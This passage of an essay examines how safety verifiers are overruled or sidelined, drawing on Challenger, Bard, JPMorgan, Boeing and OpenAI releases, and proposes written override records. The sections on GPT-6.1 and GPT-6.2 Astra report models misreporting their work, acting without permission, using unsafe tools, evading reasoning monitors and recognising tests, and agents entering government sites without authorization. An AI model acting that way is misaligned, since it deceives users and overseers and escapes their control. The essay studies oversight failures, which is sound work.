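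This account comes from OpenAI itself, a week after it finished the rollout. OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call", and a company has little reason to invent such an admission. But the account leaves out how many testers had doubts, what they wrote and how good the other results were, so an outsider can't judge how clear the warning was at the time.

### Google's reviewers and Bard

In March 2023 Google asked employees to try its chatbot Bard shortly before the public release. Bloomberg reported the next month that one employee had called Bard a pathological liar, and that another had received scuba-diving advice likely to cause serious injury or death. Members of the team that reviewed AI products for risk submitted an evaluation concluding that Bard wasn't ready. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, their leader, the head of Google's AI governance work, overruled them. Google opened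 Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21.

She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with guardrails and disclaimers. The New York Times had reported that she removed the reviewers' recommendation to block the release and played down the risks. She replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions. She also said that, because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers weren't supposed to judge whether it should go ahead.

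If she was right, the reviewers had given a verdict when Google wanted only a list of risks. A company can avoid such a misunderstanding in launch week by recording at the start whether its reviewers are advising or deciding. If the newspaper's sources were right, the senior leaders may have approved the launch without knowing that the reviewers wanted to stop it.

Google was also trying to catch up with OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT the previous November, and Microsoft, which had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February. A limited experiment is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but a diver may still follow an experimental chatbot's advice.

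Neither newspaper linked an injury to Bard's answers. Bard's most famous mistake, a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope in Google's own advertising, came in February, before the reviewers' evaluation. The Bard case is therefore better evidence of how an override happens than of the harm one can do. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, possibly some of the same ones. The team leader's replies at least confirm that her staff wrote an evaluation and that she altered it. The dispute concerns what she changed and whether the reviewers had any right to object to the launch.

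### Challenger, the night before the launch

The Challenger record is much fuller. In 1986, the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, published testimony from engineers and managers about a conference call on the evening of January 27 between NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the joints of each booster against hot gas, and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. They recommended not launching unless the seals were at least 53°F, the seal temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Temperatures were forecast to be below freezing.

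NASA's booster managers objected to the recommendation. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another, George Hardy, said it appalled him but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice, so in practice Thiokol could block the launch.

Thiokol's managers asked for a break, which lasted about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers decided to recommend the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

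The managers' main reason was that the evidence seemed inconclusive, since hot gas had damaged seals on a warm flight as well as on the coldest one. Lund testified that he and his colleagues had ended up trying to prove that the booster would fail, and couldn't. Boisjoly told the commission that this reversed the usual practice, in which the contractor had to show that it was ready to fly.

The evidence was stronger than it looked that night. The managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged seals, and the commission added the flights without damage. Seals had suffered on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, and seven of the 24 flights were bound to have damage, the chance that all four of the coldest would be among them is

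(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 300. This exaggerates the case somewhat, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. But anyone on the call could have made the comparison in a few minutes if they had thought of including the undamaged flights.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer", at the urging of NASA's booster managers and against the views of its own engineers. It also found that the NASA officials who gave the final approval didn't know about the original recommendation. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. She argued that both organizations had gradually come to accept seal damage as normal, and that the culture at NASA led people to demand numbers the engineers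 didn't have. If the commission was right, the checkers needed protection from the customer, and if Vaughan was right, the decision also needed someone who hadn't spent years getting used to the damage.

### How the objections lost

At Thiokol, the people with doubts had to prove that the launch was dangerous. OpenAI put a similar burden on its testers when it asked whether to withhold an update "despite positive evaluations", which made release the default. Evidence before a launch is usually incomplete, so whoever has to prove their case will often fail. A company can instead ask whether the product team has shown that the system is ready, and treat an unexplained doubt as a sign that the team hasn't.

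Numbers also counted for more than judgment in both cases. Boisjoly testified that when someone asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't, and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". A complete count would have supported him, so his case doesn't show that experts' feelings should outrank data. But the available numbers in both cases measured something other than what the experts were worried about. OpenAI's trial measured whether users liked the model. NASA could point to 24 flights without losing a shuttle, but by the formula for trials without a failure, 24 successes support only a claim of fewer than about 12 losses per 100 flights. Even that claim assumes the next flight will resemble the earlier ones, and this one was much colder.

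Only Bard's case clearly involved pressure from a rival. Thiokol had a customer to please, and NASA had already postponed the launch several times. OpenAI doesn't mention any competitor or deadline, and it expected the GPT-4o update to be a fairly subtle change. A company that guards against overrides only before major launches could miss an override on a small update like that.

Thiokol's engineers and Google's reviewers were also overruled by managers in their own organizations. Hardy had promised to respect Thiokol's verdict, but this didn't protect the engineers once their managers had changed it. A veto protects the people who did the analysis only if their superiors can't rewrite the result. The head of a verification team may have good reasons to disagree with the staff, but whoever decides on the release should then get both opinions, with the staff's original recommendation unchanged.

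### GPT-6.1 Astra stays on the shelf

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was less consistently honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission and to turn to outside tools even when using them might be unsafe.

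Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, put it more mildly in a statement included in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). She said the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization or on telling users what work it had done.

Jain explained the decision, but the press accounts don't make clear who made it or whether anyone argued for a release. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of such decisions and a way to find out how companies reach them. In the same collection, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information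 didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

The reports also differ on how final the decision was. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), called it a delay. According to Zeff, OpenAI planned to focus on making future models safer and expected them to be more capable as well.

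One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out seven weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on "blocker deception". According to Mowshowitz's summary of the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds similar to one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release.

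The fault may have been much smaller in the new model, or OpenAI may have judged it more leniently. Jain's statement gave no scores or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell which. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the software that monitors its written reasoning. Both make a good result on the other tests less reassuring. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was falling behind, because he already considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned and expected each new model to need more safety than the last.

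### The August pause

OpenAI had also held back work that summer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company "cannot rule out" that the first Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet its stricter security requirements and slowed development of the model, as its Preparedness Framework required.

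On August 18 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, along with many other Astra tests and training jobs that still had to move to more secure systems. OpenAI had also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, immediately after the attack on Hugging Face.

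The reports of a pause are therefore accurate, but smaller training runs continued, so the pause was narrower than a headline such as Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) might suggest. According to Liu Xiaojie's (刘晓洁) article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon and thought the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) notes that the company limited its most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

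At Thiokol, uncertainty about the danger had allowed the launch to go ahead. In August, OpenAI had a written rule that uncertainty was enough to stop work. Its staff only had to show that their tests couldn't rule out that Astra was dangerous, without proving that it was.

The pause also came when OpenAI was under financial pressure, which gave it a reason to keep training. Liu cites reports that its revenue had grown 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and that investors were disappointed by how far it trailed Anthropic. But some of the commenters Liu quotes suspected that the pause was marketing, or a convenient excuse for training runs that had gone badly, and wanted evidence that the new safeguards worked. The release of GPT-6 Astra weeks later makes a failed run look less likely for that model, but it doesn't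 show whether the runs that stayed on hold had gone badly. OpenAI published a detailed list of security changes, but outsiders had to take its word that it had made them.

### Why these objections may have prevailed

| Case | Evidence behind the objection | Who had to make their case | What waiting would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Testers' impressions | The testers | A late update to a model already in use |
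| Bard | A written risk evaluation | In dispute | More time behind ChatGPT and Bing |
| Challenger | Engineering judgment and an incomplete comparison | The engineers | Another postponement |
| August pause | Tests that couldn't rule out danger | Those who wanted to continue | Research delays and computing costs |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse test results than its predecessor's | Apparently those who wanted to release | Weeks without an improved model |

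The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra had measurements of the faults that worried them, whereas the GPT-4o testers had no sycophancy score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, already includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and avoids deceiving users. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra would have had to explain why it was worse than a model less than a month old.

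Refusing to release the model was also relatively easy because customers already had GPT-6 Astra and a better model was on its way. A startup whose only product had failed the same tests might have found a reason to release it.

The timing also favored caution. According to Beaumont, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorization. Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day. Releasing a model that misreported its own actions would have been hard to explain. But OpenAI's developer conference was also the next day, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, thought the company could have announced the model there.

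This makes it hard to credit OpenAI's approval rules. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, leadership could reject the safety group's recommendations. Nobody has reported that leadership wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra, so the case can't show whether the safety staff could have stopped a chief executive who wanted to. Evidence that they could would have to come from a case in which leadership wanted a launch, the safety staff objected, and the objection stood.

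Some of these advantages are within a company's control. For example, when a tester has only a feeling, the company can try to turn it into a measurement before launch. OpenAI's testers could have collected 100 pairs of answers from the old and new versions of GPT-4o and had colleagues mark the more flattering one in each pair, without knowing which version wrote it. If the new version were no more flattering than the old, colleagues would pick it 65 or more times in fewer than one in 500 such tests. This would have taken perhaps a day or two. A result near 50 wouldn't have proved the testers wrong, since they might have been reacting to something other than flattery, but they could have looked for that cause while the old version was still in place.

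### Overrides that nobody hears about

These cases can't show how often overruling a verifier does harm. The GPT-4o update and the Challenger launch became famous because they went wrong, and Bard's reviewers became known because people talked to reporters. If a company overrules its verifiers and the product works well, it has no accident to investigate and its employees have less reason to complain.

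Suppose AI companies override 200 negative verdicts, and 20 of the resulting releases do harm. If the public hears about half of the harmful releases but only two of the other 180, it will know of 12 overrides, 10 of which (83%) did harm, even though the true rate is 10%. If 100 releases had done harm instead, the public would know of about 51 overrides, nearly all harmful. Three known cases picked at random would all be harmful about 55% of the time if the true rate were 10%, and 94% of the time if it were 50%. Three harmful cases are therefore weak evidence about which rate is true.

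Overrides that turn out well can mislead people inside an organization. Shuttles had come back safely with damaged seals, and by Vaughan's account each safe return made the damage easier to accept. A company that counts only accidents would have recorded those launches as successes.

Negative verdicts that are upheld are also hard to judge, because nobody sees what the product would have done. GPT-6.1 Astra might have caused a serious incident, or it might have annoyed some users and helped many more. A company can learn a little by continuing to test a model it has shelved. OpenAI could run GPT-6.1 Astra through the same simulation of coding tasks, have people examine the flagged cases, and estimate how many would have harmed a customer. If almost none would have, the verifiers could look for a way to relax the pass mark before testing the next model.

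## When the verifiers are bypassed or weakened before they reach a verdict

Bypassing or weakening verifiers can prevent them from giving a negative verdict. A company might release a product without asking them, allow a week for tests that need a month, or switch to a measure the product can pass. It might also cut the team or leave its members afraid to object. Going ahead without a verdict counts as an override, but people are unlikely to record it as one if nobody wrote down an objection.

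Managers can do most of these things for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping to a schedule. An observer can look for signs of a weakened check without assuming that anyone meant to weaken it.

### Microsoft's test of Bing in India

Microsoft says that it and OpenAI established the procedures of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. The two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in another product. GPT-4 was one of the models that went through this process.

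In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. He said in the NZ Herald that he had heard Microsoft began the test without the board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

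Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw replied that the tests in India hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later confirmed the test, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes a New Yorker investigation. The magazine also reported that OpenAI had advised against it. If Shaw's denial was an honest mistake, it can't have been easy to find out from Microsoft's records which model its users had been using.

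A sign of this bypass was public before anyone understood what it meant. In February 2023, a New York Times columnist described a conversation in which Bing's chatbot called itself Sydney and declared its love for him. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India seemed to have encountered the same behavior months earlier. Semafor criticized Microsoft for not initially disclosing that it had tested the chatbot there.

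Outsiders can watch for users who describe an unannounced product. People inside the company can do better by listing every version its servers have offered to users and checking that each was approved before it was offered. This check doesn't rely on the product team to report its own experiments. The rules should also state that a small trial counts as a release, because a product team can easily think of a trial as part of testing.

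A developer can also skip a check by deciding that the rule doesn't apply. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts accused OpenAI of failing to add the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI said the framework didn't require them in that instance. In July, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had complied with the same requirement.

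OpenAI may have read its rule correctly, but an outsider who sees a danger rating with no description of the safeguards it triggers should ask why the description is missing. The answer is more convincing if someone wrote it down before the model was released.

### Testing that had to fit the launch date

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, a year before the update that flattered its users. Members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, according to three people cited in a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI's leaders had already chosen the launch date, and before the tests began they had invited employees to a party to celebrate the product.

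OpenAI fitted its safety testing of GPT-4 Omni into a single week, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. A source quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* said, "We basically failed at the process." An OpenAI spokesman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but, according to Windows Central, denied that the company had cut corners.

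Both sides could be right, because a team that works late can run every test on its list in a week and still have no time to investigate a strange result.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and others outside testers, said they'd had "just days" for evaluations that would once have taken several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 and that one current tester called the new pace reckless. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the Financial Times report, a spokesperson referred it to the updated Preparedness Framework, which couldn't show how long the testers had been given.

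A shorter schedule doesn't always mean less testing, since an automated test that once took a week may now take an hour, and a small change to a model that the company has already tested may need fewer new checks. But it does reduce how much testing people can do. Ten testers who each examine 30 conversations a day can cover 1,500 in a working week and 39,000 in six months. If they find no failures, the company could truthfully announce "no failures found" after either period. By the formula for trials without a failure, however, the week of testing supports a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 500 conversations, while the six months support a claim of fewer than 1 in 13,000.

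Only employees could see the party invitations. To judge whether testing was rushed, an outsider needs to know when the verifiers received the final version and when the model launched, and companies usually publish only the launch date. A company can promise a minimum number of working days between the two dates and restart the count whenever the engineers change the model. It should treat shortening that period as an override, just as it would treat lowering a pass mark. It can also list the tests that the verifiers planned but didn't run, since a week may be plenty for one model and far too short for another.

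### JPMorgan's new way of measuring risk

Verifiers with plenty of time can still face pressure to accept a more lenient measure. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on a group of trades in its chief investment office, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013). The bank had a limit, much like a pass mark, on the office's value at risk, which is an estimate of how much its investments could lose on a bad day.

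By January 2012 the office had exceeded both its own risk limit and the limit for the whole bank. Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) includes a passage from the Senate report describing frequent attacks on the accuracy of the risk figures by traders, analysts and even risk staff. Analysts decided that the existing model overstated the risk. In late January, while the office was still over its limits, the bank hurriedly adopted a new model without the required approval from its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

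The new model cut the calculated risk by half overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the investigation. An office 10% over its limit before such a change would be 45% under it afterwards, without selling anything. According to the summary, the office was also at about 270% of the amount permitted under another set of limits by February, and the office's head agreed to raise the limit.

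Some of the pressure left little written record. A quantitative engineer at the bank emailed a suggestion for rearranging its risk modeling to accommodate the office's growing figures. A member of the central risk-modeling group then phoned to warn of "a bit of sensitivity around this topic", according to Carrier Management (2013). According to the Senate report, risk managers considered these discussions too sensitive for email. When a verification team discusses technical questions by phone instead of in writing, a later auditor may find no record of a disagreement.

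The bank replied that it had repeatedly acknowledged mistakes. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told senators that the new model "did effectively increase the amount of risk this unit was able to take". He said he hadn't known in April that the model might have contributed to the losses, and that the bank returned to the old one once it found out (Treasury & Risk, 2012).

Checkers should be free to correct a measure that is too strict, and the old model may well have overstated some risks. The new model also doesn't account for the whole $6.2 billion loss, because people chose the trades. But the change was suspicious because the bank found a reason to calculate a lower figure just when the office needed one.

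The equivalent for the cancer model would be a new scoring script that lowers the reported share of missed tumors from 8% to 4% in a week when nobody has changed the model or the scans. To find out why, the verifiers can run both scripts on the same version of the model and ask radiologists to examine the cases that the scripts score differently. They should do this before using the new script's results in a verdict.

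But someone has to examine what is reported. JPMorgan's reports to its regulator revealed hundreds of breaches, while the regulator's officials concentrated on parts of the bank they thought were riskier. At the Senate hearing, one of them said in answer to Senator Carl Levin that the new risk measure should have been a red flag, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*.

### Boeing's survey of its own certifiers

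The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes some Boeing employees to represent it when the company's aircraft need safety approval. These employees judge Boeing's work for the regulator while Boeing pays them.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure", according to the congressional report on the 737 Max, as described in The New Daily (2020). Two crashes of that aircraft had killed 346 people. An earlier BloombergQuint article, based on a Wall Street Journal article, put the figure at about one in three. The two figures may be based on different answers or different groups.

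More than 500 employees had answered by late November 2016, according to a copy of the Journal's article in the forum post *From WSJ*. Of those, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure, but more than 80% were confident that Boeing had procedures for handling it. These percentages add up to more than 100, so at least 9% of respondents must have trusted that the procedures existed and still feared using them. A company would not learn this by asking only whether its staff know how to complain.

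Boeing also noted in its presentation of the results that "conflict can occur" when employees have to develop a technical proposal and then approve it. This combines the solution and verification roles in a single person, a version of the team merger that McGregor and Hostetler warn about.

The survey doesn't show that pressure caused the crashes. It covered employees on several aircraft programs, and someone who feels pressured may still refuse to approve a bad design. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond, although frightened employees may have been less likely to. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020.

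Boeing had therefore asked a useful question nearly two years before the first crash, but outsiders learned the answer much later, when an individual gave the survey results to Congress. Boeing hadn't included them in the documents it formally provided, and it declined to comment to the Journal. An AI company could promise to publish the results of such a survey before it knows them. Even without the results, an observer can ask whether the company surveys its verifiers and whether it has stopped.

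### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Verifiers can have too few people to reach a verdict, even when no one is pressuring them to reach a particular one. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to advise the US defense secretary on weapons testing. The military services run their own tests, and the office provides a second opinion.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing-oversight office to cut its staff from 94 people to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). He explained in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law didn't require. MeriTalk reports that he expected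 to save more than $300 million a year.

The office's budget would be cut by 80%, according to a news report cited in a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). If the budget and staffing figures are both right, the money available for each remaining employee would fall by nearly 60%, so the staffing figure alone understates the loss.

The office had 82 civilians before the order, according to Military Times (2025), so the order would also raise the share of service members from about an eighth of the staff to a third. An officer who expects to return to the Army may be less willing than a civilian to criticize an Army aircraft.

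Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. Some of the work may have been wasteful, such as if two offices were collecting the same data. But a second opinion looks redundant until it differs from the first, so anyone who removes duplicate checks should find out how often the second one caught something the first had missed.

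Cuts to the list of weapons the office reviews may matter more than cuts to its staff, because even good staff can't give a negative verdict on a weapon they don't review. In a follow-up letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office objected that the list no longer included the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, one of the Army's highest priorities, which is meant to replace or supplement some of its Black Hawk helicopters.

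An observer can track both kinds of loss by comparing the list of reviewed systems from year to year and calculating the number of systems per reviewer. For example, if a company goes from 12 verifiers covering 24 products to six covering 30, each verifier's load rises from two products to five. Job titles are a less reliable guide, as the dispute over OpenAI's reorganized Preparedness team showed.

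### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, planned to soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, according to internal documents NPR obtained in May 2025. OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) explains that, until recently, human evaluators had done almost all of the company's privacy and integrity reviews. Product developers welcomed the change because it would let them release updates faster.

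Under the plan, a product team fills out a questionnaire and receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks an AI system has identified and the requirements to meet before launch. According to TipRanks, the documents covered sensitive subjects such as AI safety and risks to young people. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still using human expertise for new and complex ones. According to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*, Meta also said that products in the European Union would go through a separate process.

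Meta's reply is partly reasonable, because reviewers who no longer have to read about a new button color have more time for a feature that affects children. But the product team supplies the answers that determine whether a change looks low-risk. If the team hasn't realized that a new feature lets strangers contact children, it won't mention this in the questionnaire, and the automated system may miss a risk that a human reviewer might have thought to ask about.

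How often people disagree with automated approvals is a better sign of trouble than the share of reviews a company automates, which is only a rough one. Unless the company checks a sample of those approvals, it doesn't know whether all the changes it classified as low-risk really are. If the system has approved 9,000 changes, reviewers could take a random 200 and review them from scratch, talking to the product teams instead of relying on the questionnaires. If they find six that should have gone to a person, the estimate for all 9,000 is 270, with a plausible range of about 100 to 580.

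### When verifiers keep their doubts to themselves

A verifier can have enough time, money and authority and still say nothing. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) studied people whose job was to bring ethical concerns into product development at technology companies. It found that company policies, everyday practice and results did not match. These employees had little formal structure behind them, so they had to rely on personal influence in companies that put products and performance metrics first.

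Ali and colleagues call ethics staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because each had to build support for an idea more or less alone, often at high personal risk. That risk could be greater for people from marginalized backgrounds. The study is qualitative, so it can show how people come to feel exposed but not how many hold back. It also covers ethics staff in general, who may have less backing than a verification team with formal power to block a release.

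OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees shows how a company can add to that fear, whether or not the dismissals were justified. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had lost their jobs. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

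OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini's publication that there was a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't specify the violations or link the dismissals to METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

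The three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had been helping with recruiting and had asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but IT didn't. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

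Balesni had been working with other companies to keep it possible to monitor AI models' reasoning. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three deny leaking information to a news site about a model that would be harder to monitor.

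The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to protect confidential information, and safety researchers can break rules like anyone else. The three are also defending their reputations. But OpenAI called its policies clear, while the letter describes internal policies for the investigation as "being developed in real time". OpenAI should be able to resolve that disagreement by publishing the relevant rules and the dates they took effect, leaving out anything sensitive.

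The dismissals can discourage other employees whichever account is true. Staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which of their own conversations with outsiders are safe, so the cautious ones may stop having them. The letter reports that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but the claim comes from people with a stake in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey to test it. Twenty House Democrats were concerned enough to ask Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

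The damage from silence depends on how many people could notice a fault. Suppose five verifiers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing one. If they all report what they notice, the company has a 97% chance of hearing about it. If fear keeps each of them quiet 60% of the time, that chance falls to 67%. If only one specialist could notice the fault, the same fear reduces the chance from 50% to 20%. Self-censorship is therefore most dangerous where the company has only one expert on a subject, and that expert is also the easiest to identify as the source of a complaint.

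Asking people directly whether they are afraid to speak won't work well, because frightened people may not admit it. Statisticians have a method for such questions, called randomized response. Each verifier privately flips a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes", and those who get tails answer truthfully whether they have held back a safety concern in the past year. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but if *y* is the share of people who gave that answer, the estimated share who held something back is

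2*y* − 1

If 65% answer "yes", the estimate is 30%. With 400 people, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, but with 40 people it is about 30 points. The method therefore suits large companies, or several smaller ones that combine their answers.

### Telling a weakened check from an ordinary change

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so an observer who notices one should ask for the record that would show whether it does.

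| Route | What an observer might notice | Innocent explanation | Record to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without review | Users describe a version that nobody has announced | An earlier approval covers the trial | An approval dated before the first outside user |
| Narrow reading of a rule | A danger rating with no account of the safeguards it triggers | The rule really doesn't apply | A written reason from before the model went into use |
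| Too little time | A fixed launch date before testing starts | Faster tests, or a small change to the product | The tests planned, run and dropped |
| Kinder measure | A sudden improvement in the score of an unchanged product | The old measure was wrong | Both measures applied to the same version |
| Pressure on reviewers | Technical disputes move from email to the phone | A call was quicker | Results of an anonymous survey |
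| Loss of staff or remit | More products per reviewer, or products that leave the list | The company removed duplicate work | What the dropped checks used to find, and who does them now |
| Automated review | Few cases reach a person | Most changes are trivial | A sample of approvals that people have reviewed again |
| Fear of speaking | Objections become rare after a dismissal | The products have improved | Serious faults found before and after release |

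The last record can help with the other routes too. Suppose verifiers find 40 serious faults before release in one year, and users find another 10 afterwards. The verifiers have caught 80% of the known faults. If they find only 15 the next year while users find 30, their share drops to a third. Better products would have reduced both numbers, but here the total has only fallen from 50 to 45, and most of the faults are now found after release.

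This figure is available only after the faults have reached users, and some faults may take years to appear. It can also change for reasons unrelated to the verifiers. If the number of users triples, they will probably find more faults even when the checking is as good as before. The company should therefore have the same number of outside testers examine each release for the same length of time, and use the number of faults they find instead.

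## Recording overrides and checking the arrangement from outside

Faults that appear after release can show that a company's checks have weakened, but not who went ahead despite a warning, or why. The company needs to record this when the decision is made, and someone outside the company needs a way to tell whether the record is complete.

### A written override

Suppose the cancer model misses 7% of tumors in patients over 80, against a pass mark of 5%, and a committee of the board lets the launch go ahead. Before the release, the committee could fill in a one-page record:

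| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The verifiers' recommendation in their own words, with the 7% result |
| Reasons | The hospitals have no radiologist at night, and the model finds most tumors hours sooner |
| Reply to each finding | Why the committee accepts the higher miss rate in older patients for now |
| Conditions | Three hospitals only, where a radiologist reads every scan the next morning |
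| Signatory | The committee's chair, by name |
| Expiry | March 31, or after 1,500 scans if that comes first |
| If nobody renews it | The software rejects scans from patients over 80 |

The verdict has to stay in the verifiers' own words because a summary by the product team could turn "do not launch" into "some concerns remain". Writing down the reasons for the override before launch stops people from revising them to look better once they know how the product did.

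Without an expiry date, an exception tends to become permanent because ending it takes effort. The expiry date, the last entry in the table, means that keeping the exception takes effort instead. Anyone who wants to renew the override should have to bring new evidence. A company that renews it for the fourth time for the same reasons has in effect lowered the pass mark, and should follow its procedure for lowering it.

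Company lawyers may reasonably object that a signed admission of a known fault would help anyone who later sues. Executives who fear a lawsuit may write something vague or press the verifiers to soften the verdict so that no override is needed. A standard form with required entries makes vagueness harder. The form should also be quick to complete, because a troublesome formal process makes informal overrides more attractive.

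### Notice to the board and protection for people who report

The head of verification should send the record to the board on the day of the decision. If the executive who overruled the verdict sends it, the board may get a milder version or nothing. The NASA officials who gave final approval to the Challenger launch never heard that the engineers had first recommended against it. If the possible harm is irreversible, the board needs the record before the release. Disputes about minor features can go into a quarterly count, because directors who receive 50 notices a month will stop reading them.

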